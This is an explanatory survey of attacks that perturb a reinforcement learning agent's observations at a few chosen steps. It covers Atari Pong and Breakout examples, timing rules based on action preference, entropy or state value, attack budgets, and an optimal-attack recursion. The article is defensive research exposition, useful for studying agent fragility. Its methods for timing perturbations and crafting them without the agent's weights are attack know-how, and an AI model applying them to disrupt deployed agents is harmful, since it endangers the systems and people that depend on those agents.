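# Attacks that perturb a reinforcement learning agent at only a few chosen time steps

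## What does it mean to attack an agent at only a few moments?

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to make a sequence of decisions that earns as much reward as possible. In 2017 several research groups showed that small changes to what a trained agent observes can make it play a video game badly, even when the changes are too small for a person to notice. The simplest attacks alter every observation, while others alter only a handful of the hundreds or thousands in an episode. To choose that handful, the attacker has to work out which decisions are worth disrupting, a question that also interests people who want to know where an agent is fragile.

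### One rally of Pong

A rally in the Atari game Pong illustrates most of the terms. In Pong, two paddles knock a ball back and forth, and a player who misses it loses a point. At each time step t, the game has a state s_t, which describes where the ball and paddles are and how they are moving. The agent receives an observation of that state, here a few images of the screen, and chooses an action a_t, such as moving its paddle up. The game then moves to its next state and returns a reward r_t, which in Pong is +1 for a point won, −1 for a point lost and 0 at every other step. The policy π is the rule that turns observations into actions, and in deep reinforcement learning a neural network computes it. The attacks described here begin after training, when the policy no longer changes. The agent under attack is called the victim agent.

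The agent tries to maximise the return, which is the total reward r_1 + r_2 + … + r_L over an episode of L steps. Many papers discount later rewards, multiplying a reward k steps ahead by γ^k for some γ between 0 and 1. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following the policy. In the well-known deep Q-network (DQN) method, a network estimates the Q-value of every action, and the agent takes the action with the largest. Other methods, such as A3C and TRPO, train a network that assigns a probability to each action.

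*Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Hong and colleagues, 2017) compares two steps in a Pong rally. At step 25 the ball is far from the agent's paddle, and up and down are worth about the same because the agent has plenty of time to undo a bad move. Altering the observation at this step did not change the reward. At step 84 the ball is about to arrive, and altering the observation made the agent switch from up to down and eventually miss the ball. *Learning key steps to attack deep reinforcement learning agents* (Yu, Chen and Lin, 2023) adds that once the ball has gone past the paddle, no move can save the point. A wrong action therefore does its harm in the short period when the ball is near the paddle but has not yet passed it. States like the one at step 84, where a wrong action loses much return that later good actions cannot recover, are critical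 states.

### What the attacker changes, and what stays as it was

An observation perturbation changes only what the agent receives at one step. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) points out that changing pixels in an Atari frame does not move the ball in the simulator. Similarly, a noisy GPS reading does not move the car. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020) introduced the formal name for this setting, the state-adversarial Markov decision process. Other attacks alter the environment itself, for example by changing friction or sending in a hostile opponent. In the state-adversarial setting, the attacker can hurt the agent only by influencing its next action.

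The quirks of neural networks probably cause much of the problem for Atari agents, but even without a network, a policy that is optimal for correct observations can do poorly when they are slightly wrong. Zhang and colleagues built a small grid world with a target and some traps, and computed the best policy exactly, without using a network. An adversary who could shift the agent's observed position by one square made it run into a trap repeatedly.

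### The uniform attack

In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017), Huang, Papernot and colleagues perturbed every step of every episode. Lin and colleagues named this the uniform attack, and later papers use it as their baseline.

The attacker uses a gradient to calculate whether making each pixel slightly brighter or darker would reduce the weight the network gives to its top-ranked action, then shifts every pixel by the same small amount ε in the harmful direction. The perturbation is δ = ε · sign(∇J), where J is a loss that grows as the top-ranked action loses weight and ∇J is its gradient with respect to the input. Each change has little effect alone, but the input contains 28,224 pixels (four images of 84 × 84), and changing them all together can make the network rank another action highest.

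Huang and colleagues tried this on four Atari games, with agents trained by three algorithms (DQN, TRPO and A3C). The networks were small by later standards, with two convolutional layers and one layer of 256 units. Pixel values ran from 0 to 1, and in many cases a perturbation of ε = 0.001 cut the agent's score by half or more. One grey level in an ordinary 8-bit image is about 0.004 on that scale, so a change of 0.001 is lost when the frame is saved in that format. An attacker working at that size has to alter the numbers on their way into the network, because changes to the image on the screen would be too coarse.

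An attacker with white-box access has the victim's network weights and can compute the gradient directly from them. There are two common ways to attack without the weights, which is called black-box access. Huang and colleagues trained a substitute agent on the same game, computed perturbations against it and fed them to the victim. This did less damage than the white-box attack, and even less when the substitute was trained with a different algorithm from the victim's, though it still lowered scores significantly on most games. Qu, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Minimalistic Attacks*, instead let the attacker query the victim by submitting an observation, reading the action probabilities, then adjusting the observation and trying again. They call the white-box assumption too optimistic because most systems do not release their weights. Pan, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing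 Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, suggest that an attacker could query an executable copy of the agent shipped to customers, for example, or an online service.

Lin and colleagues called the uniform attack "preliminary", mainly because it follows the logic of image classification, where each image is independent and any wrong label counts as a success. An attack on an agent succeeds to the extent that it reduces reward. Rewards are rare in many games, and most of a rally in Pong has none. Perturbing every step also doesn't guarantee the most damage. The 2021 work by Zhang and colleagues also trained an adversary to choose its perturbations based on their effect over the whole episode. On two simulated walking bodies, it drove the agent backwards, into large negative reward, whereas an earlier strong attack had only stopped it. So a sparse attack that "matches the uniform attack" has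 matched a convenient baseline, but may do much less damage than the worst possible attack.

### The problem with a budget

Lin and colleagues wrote the sparse version down as an optimisation problem, and most later work keeps their form. For each step t there is a binary variable b_t, equal to 1 if the attacker perturbs that step and 0 if not, and a perturbation δ_t. The attacker wants to

minimise the expected return R_1(s̄_1, …, s̄_L) over all b_1, …, b_L and δ_1, …, δ_L,

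where s̄_t = s_t + b_t · δ_t is what the agent receives, each b_t is 0 or 1, and b_1 + b_2 + … + b_L ≤ Γ.

The attack budget Γ is the largest number of steps the attacker may perturb in an episode, and Lin and colleagues intend it to be far smaller than L. The problem as written does not limit the size of each δ_t, so experiments have to add a limit. In their experiments, they stopped searching once the largest pixel change fell below 0.007, a little under two grey levels.

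Papers often report an attack rate instead of a budget. The rate is the number of perturbed steps divided by all steps in the episode, so a budget of five perturbed steps is a rate of 5% in an episode of 100 steps and 0.25% in one of 2,000. An attack that makes the agent lose sooner shortens the episode, which raises the rate even if the attack perturbs no more observations. A step is one decision, which may last longer than a frame. In Huang and colleagues' set-up, each chosen action repeats for four frames of the game, so one perturbed step causes four frames of wrong movement.

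Yu and colleagues restate the problem in a way that makes the mechanism clearer. The agent draws its action from π(s_t + b_t · δ(s_t)), and the environment draws the next state from P(s_t, a_t), the probabilities of each possible next state given the true state and the action. The perturbation appears only in the first expression.

Trying every possible schedule quickly becomes impractical. With a yes-or-no choice at each of L steps there are 2^L schedules, or about 10^30 for an episode of only 100 steps. A budget reduces this number, but not always by enough. With at most five perturbed steps out of 100 there are about 79 million schedules, and with exactly 25 there are about 2.4 × 10^23. The attacker must also choose a continuous perturbation δ_t for each attacked step, so the full problem is a mixed-integer programme.

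The attacker also can't rely on a recording of the clean rally to score each step in advance. If perturbing step 84 makes the paddle go down instead of up, the frame at step 85 shows the paddle somewhere it never was in the recording. Every later frame may differ too, and so may the agent's response to it, so the scores from step 85 onwards describe a different sequence of play. The effects of two perturbed steps also need not add up, since the agent might recover from either wrong move alone and still lose the point to both together. Yu and colleagues also note that the environment may be random. In that case, even an attacker who ran every schedule once would have only one sample of each schedule's return, which is not enough to know the expected return the attacker wants to minimise.

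If an agent has memory, a perturbation can also affect later steps through that memory. *ARB4WM* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tests agents of the Dreamer family, which learn an internal model of their environment and carry a summary of the past from step to step. A perturbed observation can corrupt that summary, and the corruption can persist after the attacker has stopped. For such an agent, the summary may therefore still be corrupted when b_t = 0, even though the current observation is clean.

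### When to attack and how to attack

Lin and colleagues split the problem into two parts instead of solving it exactly. The "when" part sets the b_t using a timing rule, a procedure that decides at each step whether to perturb. Their rule perturbs when the agent strongly prefers one action to another. The "how" part then finds a δ_t for the chosen step, using any existing method for fooling a neural network. *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) splits the problem the same way. Yu and colleagues go further and treat perturbation generation as a ready-made procedure to call, so their timing method works with either white-box or black-box perturbations.

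It is convenient to treat when to attack and how to perturb the agent as separate choices, but they depend on each other. Kos and Song (2017) checked each of Pong's six valid actions in *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies* and found that several are duplicates, leaving only up, down and doing nothing. A perturbation that only changes the agent's preferred action could therefore replace one "up" with another and waste the step. This is one reason to target a particular bad action. Lin and colleagues target the action the agent prefers least, while Sun and colleagues use the timing method to choose the target as well. The attack can succeed only if the target action is inducible, meaning that a perturbation of the permitted size can make the agent take it in that state. If no harmful action is inducible, attacking at that moment is useless, even if the moment looks critical.

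### Why attackers say they want few steps

The most common reason given for attacking at only a few steps is stealth. Lin and colleagues say that an attacker who perturbs every observation is more likely to be caught. Sun and colleagues say that altered inputs at too many steps can be "easily detected and corrected by the agent", and Qu and colleagues expect their restricted attacks to be much harder to identify. This is a plausible assumption, but neither Lin and colleagues nor Sun and colleagues tested their attacks against a detector.

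Another reason to attack at only a few moments is to save effort. Kos and Song argue that an attack is easier to perform if it needs fewer injections, and Yu and colleagues mention the work of generating, injecting and hiding perturbations. The saving would matter more when the attacker doesn't have the agent's weights. With the weights, a perturbation takes one gradient computation, which Pan and colleagues class as fast enough for real time. Without them, their basic query method needs two queries for every number in the input, or 56,448 queries for the Pong input described above, which they class as too slow. But an attacker can also save computation without attacking less often. When Kos and Song computed a new perturbation only every tenth frame and reused it on the frames in between, their A3C Pong agent did as badly as when they computed a new one for every frame.

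The third reason is that the attacker may not be able to reach every observation. In *ARB4WM*, Zhang and colleagues mention limited computation, communication bandwidth and sensing opportunities. In *ANNIE*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), who attack models that steer robot arms from camera images, raise limited access to the input stream. Qu and colleagues imagine a hospital system in which the delay between taking a medical image and acting on it would leave time for tampering. The concern is reasonable, but it fits some attacks better than others. The sparse attack in *ARB4WM* alters every nth frame on a fixed schedule, so it doesn't need to monitor the observations. A timing rule that waits for the ball to come near the paddle has to read every observation to choose a few, so it suits an attacker who can watch continuously but alter observations only occasionally.

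## Can the agent's own outputs show an attacker when to strike?

An attacker who watches every observation but alters only a few must decide whether to alter each one as it arrives, without knowing how the rest of the episode will go. Using the outputs of the agent's own network takes the least extra computation, because the network already computes a probability or a Q-value for each action at every observation. Some networks also estimate future return. The earliest timing rules, from 2017 and 2019, reduce these outputs to one number per step and perturb the observation when that number crosses a threshold.

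### Attacking when the agent has a strong preference

Lin and colleagues call their rule the strategically-timed attack. They reason that if a well-trained agent gives every action the same probability, any action will do, whereas a strong preference suggests that the agent would lose reward by acting differently. For an agent that outputs probabilities, such as A3C, they measure this with the action preference gap:

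c(s_t) = max_a π(s_t, a) − min_a π(s_t, a).

The gap c(s_t) is 0 when all actions are equally likely and 1 when the agent is certain of one action. The attacker picks a threshold β in advance and perturbs the observation (b_t = 1) whenever c(s_t) ≥ β. In the Pong rally described earlier, the gap is below the threshold at step 25 and above it at step 84, when the ball is about to arrive.

A DQN agent outputs Q-values instead of probabilities, so Lin and colleagues first convert them with the softmax function:

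p(a) = exp(Q(s_t, a)/T) / [exp(Q(s_t, a_1)/T) + … + exp(Q(s_t, a_m)/T)],

where m is the number of actions and T is a positive number called the temperature. The gap is then the largest p(a) minus the smallest. A low temperature exaggerates the differences between Q-values and a high one flattens them. The DQN agent takes the action with the largest Q-value whatever the temperature, so T is only a setting in the attacker's calculation. Lin and colleagues set it to 1.

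The softmax temperature can determine whether the attacker strikes. Take a state with three actions whose Q-values are 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8. At temperature 1, the softmax gives probabilities of about 0.37, 0.33 and 0.30, so the gap between the highest and lowest is about 0.07. At temperature 0.05, the probabilities are about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, and the gap is about 0.85. An attacker with a threshold of β = 0.5 would perturb the observation only in the second case, even though the agent and state are the same. A threshold therefore can't be interpreted without the temperature. Multiplying every reward by 20 would change the gap in the same way as lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.05, so the threshold also depends on the scale of the rewards.

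Choosing a new threshold for each temperature doesn't fully solve the problem, because the temperature can also change which of two states has the larger preference gap. Suppose the Q-values are 1.0, 0.9 and 0.0 in one state and 1.0, 0.3 and 0.3 in another. At temperature 1 the gaps are 0.28 and 0.25, so an attacker who can perturb only one step would choose the first state. At temperature 0.1 the gaps are 0.73 and 1.00, so the attacker would choose the second. At high temperatures the preference gap is roughly proportional to the difference between the highest and lowest Q-values, while at low temperatures it depends mostly on the difference between the highest and second highest. The better target depends on which actions the perturbation can induce. If it can force the worst action, the agent loses more in the first state (1.0 against 0.7). If it can only force the runner-up, the agent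 loses just 0.1 in the first state and still loses 0.7 in the second, so the second is a much better target.

The gap also depends on how the game lists its actions. Some of Pong's actions are duplicates, so an agent that is certain to move the paddle up may split its probability evenly between two actions that both do this. Its preference gap is then 0.5, whereas it would be 1 if only one action moved the paddle up.

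### Attacking when the agent is confident

The preference gap ignores every action except the most and least likely. Qu and colleagues use the whole distribution instead, through its normalised entropy:

ζ_t = −[p(a_1) log p(a_1) + … + p(a_m) log p(a_m)] / log m.

Entropy measures how evenly the agent's policy spreads probability over its m possible actions. Dividing entropy by log m puts it on a scale from 0, when one action has all the probability, to 1, when all m actions are equally likely.

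Qu and colleagues perturb a frame only when ζ_t is below a threshold ζ*, which means when the agent is confident. They leave alone the frames where the agent is undecided and easy to push. The 2019 version of their paper confusingly called ζ_t the "attack significance", although the most significant frames have the lowest values. A later revision renamed it "attack uncertainty". In the paper's Pong example, the low-entropy frames are the ones with the ball close to the paddle, so the rule follows the same intuition as Lin and colleagues' rule.

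The two rules always rank states in the same order when there are only two actions, but they can disagree when there are three or more. For example, action probabilities of (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) both give a gap of 0.5, but their entropies are 0.63 and 0.82. An attacker with an entropy threshold of ζ* = 0.7 would perturb only the first state. That could be a poor choice, because the agent's top two actions there are equally probable, and a perturbation that only changes its top action will probably swap one for the other.

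### Attacking when the agent expects a high return

Kos and Song time their attack using the value of the state, V(s), the return the agent can expect from that state if it follows its policy. An A3C network learns to estimate this value alongside its action probabilities. The attacker computes V from the clean frame and perturbs the frame only if V is above a threshold, which Kos and Song set to 1.4 for Pong. They want to disrupt the agent when it is close to earning a reward.

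A state's value measures how well things are going for the agent, whereas the other two rules are meant to measure how much the next choice matters. Adding 1 to every Q-value in the earlier example shows the difference. The table assumes that the agent takes the action with the highest Q-value, so V equals that Q-value.

| Q-values | Temperature | Preference gap | Normalised entropy | State value |
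|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, 0.9, 0.8 | 1 | 0.07 | 0.997 | 1.0 |
| 1.0, 0.9, 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.40 | 1.0 |
| 2.0, 1.9, 1.8 | 1 | 0.07 | 0.997 | 2.0 |

The extra 1 cancels out of the softmax, so the gap and the entropy stay the same, but the value rises from 1.0 to 2.0 and crosses the threshold of 1.4. Something like this can happen in Pong once the ball has passed the opponent's paddle. The agent is about to win the point whatever it does, so every action has a high Q-value. Changing the temperature, by contrast, changes the gap and the entropy a lot but not the value. The value threshold still depends on the game's scoring, because 1.4 is a high value when each point counts for 1 and almost nothing when scores run into the thousands.

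A related measure is the variance of the Q-values across actions, which needs no temperature parameter and doesn't change when the same constant is added to every Q-value. Pan and colleagues used this variance to choose frames, then queried the agent on those frames to estimate an attack gradient. The attack was more effective with the largest-variance frames than with the smallest-variance ones.

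The rules also differ in what the attacker must see. A3C uses its value estimate only for training, so a developer could leave it out of the finished agent. The attacker needs the probabilities or Q-values of all the actions to calculate the gap or the entropy. If the agent reveals only the action it takes, the attacker has to calculate all of these numbers from a substitute agent.

### A quarter of the steps

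Lin and colleagues tested their rule on DQN and A3C agents in the Atari games Ms. Pac-Man, Pong, Seaquest, Qbert and Chopper Command. They chose games of varying difficulty, from Pong, which such agents play better than people, to Ms. Pac-Man, which the agents play worse than people. They made the perturbations with Carlini and Wagner's method (C&W), which searches for a small change that makes the network produce a chosen output, in this case the agent's least preferred action. The changes stayed within the pixel limit of 0.007 given earlier. They used C&W rather than the faster gradient-sign method because C&W had already broken several defences.

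Each agent was attacked using a series of thresholds, each of which produced a different attack rate. The lowest of these rates that reduced the agent's reward to its level under the uniform attack was, on average, 25% of the steps in an episode.

So an attacker could leave out about three quarters of the perturbations and do the same damage. This doesn't yet show that the preference gap is good at choosing the remaining quarter, because perturbing every step may be more than an attacker needs. Lin and colleagues compared their attack with perturbing every step. To isolate the effect of timing, they would also have needed to compare it with perturbing a random 25% of steps.

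They also found that the DQN agents were more vulnerable than the A3C agents in every game except Pong. A3C generally scores higher on Atari, so they suggested that stronger agents may be more robust. Qu and colleagues later found the opposite in Space Invaders, where an agent trained with A2C, a close relative of A3C, started with a higher score than the DQN agent, but its score fell faster under attack.

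### The same number of perturbations at different moments

Kos and Song made the comparison that Lin and colleagues left out, though only for one A3C agent playing Pong. The agent saw a single greyscale image of 42 × 42 pixels, and the perturbations used the gradient-sign method with ε = 0.001. One attack perturbed every tenth frame, or about 125 frames per episode on average. The other perturbed only frames where the agent's value estimate was above 1.4, or about 120 per episode. The value-based attack did much more damage with slightly fewer perturbations than the fixed-interval attack, which was not particularly effective.

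This is the best evidence in the early papers that timing matters, but the two attacks also space their perturbed frames differently. The state's value probably changes gradually as the ball crosses the screen, so frames with values above 1.4 are likely to be consecutive. The blind attack always leaves nine clean frames between perturbed ones, which gives the agent time to correct a wrong move. Some of the advantage may therefore come from perturbing several frames in a row, regardless of when. A third attack, with runs of similar length at random times, would have distinguished the two explanations.

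The variant that reused each perturbation until the next one was computed supports this reading. It worked as well as the full attack, but it computed perturbations on the same schedule as the blind attack. The extra damage therefore came entirely from applying out-of-date perturbations to the frames that the blind attack left clean.

### A few pixels in a few frames

To find out how little an attacker needs, Qu and colleagues restricted the attack in three ways. The attacker could see only the agent's inputs and outputs, change only a few pixels in a frame, and perturb only frames with low entropy. They tested agents trained with DQN, A2C, PPO2 and ACKTR on Pong, Breakout, Space Invaders, Seaquest, Qbert and Beam Rider. The agents all came from a public collection and used the same network design.

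Without the agent's weights, the attacker cannot calculate which pixels to change, so Qu and colleagues searched for them with a genetic algorithm. It starts with ten random candidates, each a list of pixel positions and new brightness values, and tries each one on the agent. To score a candidate, it takes the highest probability among the other actions and subtracts the probability of the action the agent originally preferred. A positive score means that the agent has changed its choice, and the search stops. Otherwise the algorithm keeps the best candidates, mixes and mutates them, and tries again, for up to 400 evaluations per frame. A chosen pixel can take any brightness from black to white, so the attack changes few pixels but can change each one a lot. Lin and colleagues instead changed the whole image by an amount too small to notice.

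The first experiments perturbed every frame whose entropy was below average, changing between one and ten pixels. In most games, four pixels or fewer were enough to fool the agents almost completely. In Breakout, changing one pixel cut all four agents' scores by more than half, and in Qbert, changing two pixels reduced the DQN agent's score from 10,000 to zero.

Qu and colleagues then fixed the number of pixels at four and varied the entropy threshold. In Breakout, the PPO2, A2C and ACKTR agents scored nothing once the threshold was above 0.3. In Qbert, all four agents dropped below 2,000 points only when the threshold was above 0.6, and PPO2 fell from 14,000. In Pong and Seaquest, the DQN agents kept most of their score until the threshold was close to 1, where the attack perturbs nearly every frame.

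The DQN agents' resistance may come largely from how Qu and colleagues calculated the entropy. They passed the Q-values through a softmax, which they suggest leaves far fewer frames below any given threshold. For example, suppose that one action in Pong wins the point and two others lose it, so that the Q-values are 1, −1 and −1. Although the choice decides the point, the normalised entropy at temperature 1 is still 0.61. An attacker using a threshold of 0.3 would skip this frame, and the agent would look robust because it had not been attacked there.

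The paper's best-known result comes from a final experiment on Breakout that perturbed only one pixel per frame. Perturbing six frames on average cut the DQN agent's score from 224 to 13.7. Qu and colleagues report an average of 535 frames, so the attack perturbed about 1% of them. Breakout gives the player five lives and takes one for each missed ball, so six frames is only slightly more than one per life. Qu and colleagues also report a large drop for the PPO2 agent with 27 perturbed frames. The difference between 6 and 27 is weak evidence of which agent is more fragile, because both attacks used the same threshold and perturbed every frame that fell below it, and the PPO2 agent might have failed with fewer.

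In all six games, the total number of frames fell as the number of perturbed frames rose, most clearly in Breakout. The lower totals push the attack rates up. Like Lin and colleagues' experiments, these varied the threshold but did not compare the selected frames with the same number of randomly chosen ones.

Finding the pixels to perturb takes many queries, but here too an old perturbation can help. Qu and colleagues attacked four random frames in each game, starting the search either from random candidates or from a set that included the best perturbation for the previously attacked frame. Including the old perturbation made the search much faster, and on some frames that perturbation worked immediately. On others, the random start took far longer or found nothing.

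### How the rules did in later tests

Later papers mostly use these rules as baselines for their own attacks. Their results show how the rules perform on other agents, but the researchers had no particular reason to tune the rules well. When Sun and colleagues ran Lin and colleagues' rule on A3C agents, it had to perturb six steps in Pong (9.0% of steps) and five in Breakout (4.5%) to match their own attack. These figures imply episodes of only about 67 and 111 steps, which suggests that Sun and colleagues counted a single point or life as an episode. The rates are therefore hard to compare with the original 25%, which was an average over five games.

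Whether careful timing helps can also depend on the perturbation method. *Deep-Attack over the Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) compares the strategically-timed attack with the uniform attack on five games, using a score that combines damage with stealth. With the gradient-sign method, the timed attack scored higher in Pong (0.86 against 0.77), Seaquest and Boxing, and lower in the other two games. The pattern was the same with a stronger method that repeats the gradient step several times. With C&W, which Lin and colleagues had used successfully, the timed attack scored 0.07 in Pong and between 0.40 and 0.62 in the other games. Because the score counts stealth, it probably favours attacks that perturb fewer steps, so the narrow wins are weak evidence that the timed attack did more damage.

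In *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning*, He, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested versions of the attacks by Lin and colleagues and by Kos and Song on Breakout. The victims were DQN, A3C, TRPO and PPO agents that scored between 356 and 427 without an attack. The table gives the range of their scores under each attack, where lower scores mean more damage.

| Attack | With the victim's weights | With a substitute agent |
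|---|---|---|
| Gradient-sign method at every step | 34–41 | 118–130 |
| Kos and Song | 31–39 | 88–95 |
| Lin and colleagues | 44–58 | 68–70 |

When the attacker had the victim's weights, all three attacks cut the score by more than four fifths. He and colleagues write that the timed attacks are weaker than the every-step attack because critical states are hard to find. Their results support this for Lin and colleagues' rule. But Kos and Song's attack did slightly better than the every-step attack on three of the four agents, although the differences were smaller than the variation between runs.

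The results with a substitute agent are stranger, because the attacks that perturbed fewer steps did more damage. Timing alone is unlikely to explain this. In its original form, Lin and colleagues' attack steers the agent towards its least preferred action, whereas the gradient-sign attack only pushes it away from its most preferred one. If He and colleagues kept that target, it could explain much of the difference.

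Their measurements also bear on the claim that attacking fewer steps saves effort. For Pong, they report 5.3 milliseconds per perturbed observation for the every-step attack and 13.4 for Lin and colleagues' attack, and they attribute the extra time to looking for critical frames and checking thresholds. These figures are the total time divided by the number of perturbed observations, so an attacker who perturbed a quarter of the steps would need about 3.4 milliseconds per step of the game. That is about 37% less time than the every-step attack takes, rather than the 75% less one might expect.

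### Choosing the threshold

None of these rules takes the attack budget Γ as an input. Lin and colleagues' rule has only the threshold β, so the number of steps it selects varies with the episode. Sun and colleagues criticise the rule for this. An attacker could stop after Γ steps, but if β is too low, the first moderately critical steps will use up the budget, and if β is too high, much of it may go unused. One sensible way to set the threshold is to measure how often the agent's outputs cross each level in episodes without an attack, but an attack leads the agent into states it rarely visits otherwise, where the frequencies may differ. Both timed attacks had weak results on simulated robots, which He and colleagues blame on poorly chosen thresholds and the difficulty of finding critical frames.

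The preference gap and the entropy also need a list of separate actions. An agent that can steer a car at any angle between full left and full right has no least preferred action for Lin and colleagues' formula to use. To test the rule in the driving simulator TORCS, Sun and colleagues had to train a new A3C agent that chose between seven steering positions. An attack using the rule had to perturb 80 of the 400 steps in an episode to match an attack that perturbed only one, partly because the agent had strong preferences on straight stretches of road, where a wrong turn did little harm. The formula can also be used outside games if the agent chooses from a list of actions. *Baiting AI* (2026) applies it to decide when to delay messages in a control system for tanks that mix liquids.

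## What would the best choice of moments be, and why do simple rules miss it?

An attacker who knew exactly how the game works and how the agent responds in every state could do better than the early timing rules. In a small enough game, the attacker could compute the best moments exactly.

### Counting the strikes that are left

Suppose the agent is in state s and the attacker has k strikes left, where a strike is one perturbed step. If the agent has no memory, the attacker's best choices from then on depend only on s and k, not on how the game got there. The attacker therefore has to solve the problem only once for each combination of s and k.

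Let W_k(s) be the agent's expected return from s if the attacker makes the best use of k strikes. With none left, the agent plays on undisturbed, so W_0(s) is its ordinary value V(s). With at least one left, W_k(s) is the lower of two quantities:

leave the observation alone: r(s, π(s)) + γ E[W_k(s′)]

strike: min over a in I(s) of { r(s, a) + γ E[W_{k−1}(s′)] }

Here π(s) is the agent's own choice of action, s′ is the state the action leads to, and E averages over random outcomes. I(s) is the set of inducible actions. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* gives each state a set of allowed observations, and I(s) contains every action the agent takes in response to at least one of them.

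The attacker computes these values backwards from the end of the episode, first for k = 0, then for k = 1, and so on. If the episode has a fixed length, the attacker needs a separate value for each step. A game with 1,000 states, 100 steps and a budget of five needs 600,000 values, compared with about 79 million possible schedules. Doubling the episode's length doubles the number of values but multiplies the number of schedules by about 33. The recursion avoids the exponential growth that partly led Lin and colleagues to settle for a rule of thumb.

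Choosing when to attack during the episode also lets the attacker react. If the ball is equally likely to arrive at step 84 or step 90, an attacker who has to pick one step in advance will be wrong half the time, while one who chooses during the episode can wait for the ball.

Mannor, Mebel and Xu (2012), in *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice*, derived a recursion of this form to plan for an environment that departs from its usual behaviour only a limited number of times, such as a helicopter route with occasional storms. An imaginary opponent, Nature, decides when the departures happen, and the planner picks the best action knowing how many remain. A victim agent with a fixed policy does not plan this way, so only Nature's choices need to be computed. Computing time grows in proportion to the number of steps and the number of permitted departures.

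*Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) shows more generally that attacking a fixed policy is itself a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical form of a reinforcement learning problem. The attacker can solve it in time polynomial in the size of the original environment. The paper limits the attacker to a set of allowed manipulations instead of a number of attacks, but the same approach handles a budget if the state includes k, the number of attacks left. When k reaches 0, the attacker can only show the agent the true observation.

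Some environments, such as Atari games, have far too many possible inputs for the attacker to list. Russo and Proutiere (2019), in *Optimal Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Policies*, point out that the positions of the ball and the two paddles are enough to describe the state of Pong, which makes the problem much smaller. But the attacker still has to find out which actions it can induce in each state, and that depends on the pixels.

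### One strike left

With one strike left, the agent plays undisturbed after it, so its ordinary Q-values give the exact consequence of each wrong action. If they are correct, striking in state s costs the agent

ℓ(s) = V(s) − min over a in I(s) of Q(s, a).

If the agent always takes the action with the highest Q-value and the attacker can make it take any action, this loss equals the value gap, the difference between the highest and lowest Q-values.

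A large loss isn't a sufficient reason to strike, because a better opportunity may come later. Let D_1(s) be the most that one well-timed strike can cost the agent from s onwards. Then

D_1(s) = max{ ℓ(s), γ E[D_1(s′)] },

where s′ is the state that the agent's own action leads to. This is an optimal stopping problem, in which someone sees a series of offers and has to decide when to accept one. Suppose that a strike now would cost the agent 0.6. The next step is the last chance, and a strike there will cost either 1.0 or 0.4 with equal probability. Without discounting, waiting is worth 0.7 on average, so the attacker should wait. If the two possibilities were 0.7 and 0.4, waiting would be worth only 0.55 and the attacker should strike now. The right threshold therefore depends on what lies ahead, whereas the early rules use the same threshold throughout.

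ACSAC's *Full Program*, the programme of a computer security conference, includes a study of when to attack an industrial process. One of the study's tools is the secretary problem, in which an employer interviews candidates one at a time and can't go back to anyone already rejected. This suits an attacker who doesn't know which opportunities are coming. But the standard version assumes that candidates arrive in random order, whereas a ball approaching the paddle signals that a better moment is near.

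### What a second strike changes

Financial contracts called swing options pose a similar problem with several decisions. The holder can exercise a right, such as selling at a fixed price, up to n times. *mlOSP* (2020) values these contracts by tracking how many rights remain, much as the attacker tracks k. *Optimal multiple stopping with random waiting times* (2012) explains that standard models require a waiting period between exercises because otherwise the holder would use all the rights at the best moment.

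Exercising an option in these models leaves the market price alone. Making an agent take a wrong action changes the next state of the game, so one strike can change what a later one is worth. Let D_k(s) = V(s) − W_k(s) be the damage that k strikes can do from s. The total damage from inducing action a now, and then using the remaining strikes well, is

[V(s) − Q(s, a)] + γ E[D_{k−1}(s′)],

where s′ is the state that a leads to. The first term is the cost of the wrong action if the attacker then stops. The second is the damage that the remaining strikes can do from the new state. Lin and colleagues' preference gap is a stand-in for the first term, and nothing in the early rules corresponds to the second.

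### A first strike that costs nothing

Yu and colleagues built a small example in which the second term alone determines the best steps to attack. The agent goes left or right at steps 0, 1 and 2, then collects one reward. The eight possible rewards, from left to right, are 1, −1, 0.99, −1, 0, −1, 1 and −10. The discount factor is 0.9. The agent knows the exact Q-values and plays optimally, and the attacker can reverse up to two of its choices.

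Without an attack, the agent goes left three times and earns 1. Going right, right and then left would also earn 1, so both directions at step 0 have a Q-value of 0.9 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.81. The table shows where each schedule leads.

| Perturbed steps | Final reward |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.99 |
| 2 | −1 |
| 0 and 1 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | −1 |
| 0 and 2 | −10 |
| 0, 1 and 2 (over budget) | −1 |

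The best schedule strikes at steps 0 and 2. The strike at step 0 sends the agent right. At step 1 it goes right again without a strike, because right has a Q-value of 0.9 and left has 0. It then reaches a state where one action earns 1 and the other loses 10, and the second strike makes it take the action that loses 10.

The recursion finds this schedule by working backwards. If the agent has gone right at step 0, one more strike can lower its expected return to 0.9 × (−10) = −9. If it has gone left, even two strikes can lower it only to 0.9 × (−1) = −0.9. Discounting by one more step gives −8.1 for striking at step 0 and −0.81 for waiting, so the attacker strikes.

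Kos and Song's rule attacks when the state value is high. The values are 0.81 at step 0, 0.9 at step 1 and 0.99 at step 2, so it selects steps 1 and 2. Lin and colleagues' rule selects the same steps, because the two Q-values at step 0 are equal, which makes the preference gap there zero. The agent ends with −1 under both rules.

Changing the threshold doesn't help. If it is low enough for either rule to strike at step 0, the rule also strikes at step 1 and runs out of strikes, which leaves the agent with a reward of 0. The preference gap at step 1 is only about 0.0045 at a softmax temperature of 1. With a more typical threshold, Lin and colleagues' rule would strike only at step 2, and the reward would still be −1.

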